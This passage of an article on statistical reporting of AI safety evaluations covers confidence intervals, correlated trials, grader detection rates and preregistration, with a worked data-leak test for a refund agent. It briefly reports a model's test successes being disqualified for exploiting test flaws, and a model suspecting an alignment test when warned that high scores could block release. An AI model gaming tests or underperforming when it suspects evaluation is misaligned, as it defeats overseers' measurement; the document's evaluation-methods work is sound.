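The first item is often missing. Cotra complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. In its August risk report, Anthropic graded its main claims about misalignment in words such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Words may be the best option for hidden misalignment, which no number of trials can rule out. But a company has no good reason to leave out the number for failures it can count, such as unauthorised payments.

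Evaluators often report how well the grader agrees with people. Anthropic's criteria for the wellbeing evaluations it funds recommend checking graders against human experts' labels, reporting the agreement, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. These are good practices, but the agreement rate alone is nearly useless when failures are rare. If 1 session in 1,000 is a failure, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the experts 99.9% of the time. A report should therefore also give the share of real failures that the grader caught and the number of real failures used to calculate that share.

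Testers should also decide beforehand which trials they will throw out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR measured the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers disqualified successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. In a safety test, testers might have to decide how to count sessions that crash before the agent has a chance to do anything wrong. Counting them as clean would make the agent look safer than the test showed, and a tester who already knew the results might be tempted to do so.

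Kaur notes that early drug approvals treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until failures such as thalidomide led to requirements for larger trials registered in advance. Kaur recommends that AI developers likewise register their harm categories, target rates, sampling plans and decision rules before deciding whether to deploy.

Kaur's reporting template has 22 rows. Some cover whether good results carry over to rewordings, translations and role-play versions of the same requests, and to types of attack that the developer held back. A model can learn to refuse one phrasing of a request but still help with the same harm when the request is worded differently. The last row is for failures that may be too rare for any practical test to detect. Kaur wants developers to state that clean test runs can't show the system is safe from such failures, and to name the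 other evidence they rely on.

A report should also include the conditions under which its result no longer applies. Srivastava proposes tying each piece of evidence to an exact configuration of the system and listing the components it depends on. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. For example, if the refund company replaced its payment software, it would have to repeat the payment tests but might keep its results on rude replies. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions.

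### What official guidance covers

The AAIMES Network is an international group of government bodies that evaluate AI. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

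Overlap is only a rough check, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is too large to be chance. Here the difference could still be chance. Even if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly and four more, equally good models would produce four differences that all favour the second 1 time in 16.

OpenAI's playbook is mainly about whether a test's setup allowed the model to perform as well as it can. It covers claims that a model has an ability, that safeguards withstand attack, and that one model outperforms another. For each, OpenAI wants reports to describe the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work, and the budget, such as how many tokens the model may use. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks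 by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI therefore recommends calling such a score a lower bound on the model's ability. A lower bound can't support a claim that the model is unable to carry out an attack, because that claim needs an upper bound.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for problems such as leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. In one test, the evaluation company Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of its reasoning records, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a version of the test without the warning. Publishing both results shows readers that the correct answers are some evidence against deliberate underperformance, and why that evidence is limited.

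The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test a model's *propensity* to misbehave, meaning how likely it is to do harm when it could. Testing propensity is the main subject of Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. Because this claim compares two models, it can require thousands of prompts per model when failures are rare.

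The AAIMES Network and OpenAI both want evaluators to state the claim and describe the system they tested, but they give less advice on statistics. OpenAI's closing list of what future standards should require includes the number of attempts a model may make, but no sample size or confidence interval. The network recommends confidence intervals. Neither document discusses stopping rules or dependent trials, so an evaluator could follow all this advice and still treat 3,000 rewordings of 40 scenarios as 3,000 independent trials.

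The network also recommends disclosing conflicts of interest. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a good model. In it, Jurkovic and colleagues explained that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, that they had less access to information than Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators, and that they made minor wording changes after Anthropic commented.

The network advises against publishing dangerous questions, working attack methods, or so much of a test that developers could train models on it. Evaluators can share more with governments and with the developer whose model they tested. They can still publish how many trials they ran, how many failed, and how the trials were clustered, since those numbers would rarely help an attacker.

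### One test from plan to report

Suppose the refund company also wants to claim that its agent leaks one customer's data to another in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions with ordinary customers. A session counts as a failure if the agent discloses any of another customer's details. The company plans to write 40 scenarios and run each one 75 times, for 3,000 sessions. If the sessions were independent and the grader perfect, zero failures would give an upper limit of 0.0998%, just below the claimed 0.1%.

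The company can check this plan before running any sessions by calculating the limit that a clean run would give. It estimates from an earlier version of the agent that ρ, the correlation between sessions from the same scenario, is 0.02. The design effect is then 1 + 74 × 0.02, or 2.48, so the 3,000 sessions are equivalent to about 1,210 independent ones, which give a limit of about 0.25%. The grader catches only 90% of leaks, and dividing by 0.9 raises the limit to about 0.27%, or 1 in 364. The test therefore can't support the claim, even if every session is clean.

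Running more sessions of the same 40 scenarios would not fix the plan, because their effective sample size can never exceed 2,000, which corresponds to a limit of about 0.17%.

The company needs more scenarios. With five sessions per scenario, the design effect falls to 1.08. For a 90% grader, the clean-run formula gives 3,328 independent sessions, and multiplying by 1.08 raises that to about 3,600, spread over 720 scenarios. This plan uses only a fifth more sessions than the first plan but 18 times as many scenarios.

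The design effect is an approximation, but it is conservative here. The beta-binomial model gives limits of about 0.18% for the first plan and 0.096% for the second, so the verdicts don't change.

The value of ρ matters more than the choice of model, and 0.02 is optimistic compared with most published estimates. By the design-effect approximation, higher values would change the results as follows:

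| ρ | Limit from 40 scenarios, 75 sessions each | Limit from 720 scenarios, 5 sessions each | Sessions needed at 5 per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.27% | just under 0.10% | 3,595 |
| 0.1 | 0.93% | 0.13% | 4,660 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.17% | 5,995 |

If a scenario costs $20 to write and a session costs $1, the plan with 720 scenarios costs $18,000. If ρ is 0.02, the earlier formula for dividing a budget shows that the cheapest plan has about 31 sessions per scenario. That plan needs 172 scenarios and 5,332 sessions, and costs less than $9,000. But if ρ turned out to be 0.1, it would give a limit of about 0.25%, compared with 0.13% for the more expensive plan. The extra money protects against a wrong guess about ρ, which a run with no failures cannot correct.

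The grader's 90% detection rate is also an estimate. If it comes from the grader catching 45 of 50 planted leaks, allowing for its uncertainty as before raises the requirement to about 5,100 sessions over 1,020 scenarios.

Some automated monitors catch less than that. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The classifier may also have missed some harmful conversations, so Claude may have caught less than 78% of them all. Even if a leak grader were known to catch exactly 78% of leaks, the company would need about 4,150 sessions instead of 3,600.

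With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the grader would flag about 51 of the 5,100 sessions by mistake, which one person could check in a day or two. The company should also consider how likely a good agent is to pass. An agent that leaks data once in 10,000 sessions has about a 64% chance of completing the test without a confirmed leak. Allowing one confirmed leak would raise that chance to about 85% but require about 7,700 sessions. The company accepts the lower chance and writes down the plan before starting the test.

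If the test finds no leaks, the company could report the result like this:

> The company claims that version 4.2 of its refund agent discloses one customer's data to another in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions with ordinary customers. From 9 to 13 November 2026, it ran 5,100 sessions, five for each of 1,020 scenarios drawn at random from October's conversations. A model grader flagged 54 sessions. A person read all 54 and found no leaks. The grader had caught 45 of 50 planted leaks. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is just under 0.1%. It allows for missed leaks and assumes a correlation of 0.02 between sessions from the same scenario, estimated from version 4.1. The company fixed the number of sessions, the definition of a leak and the pass mark on 2 November, and excluded no sessions. The result does not cover deliberate attacks or later versions.

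A reader who thinks a correlation of 0.02 is too low can redo the calculation. At 0.1, the same 5,100 sessions give an upper limit of about 0.13%, so that reader should not accept the claim yet.
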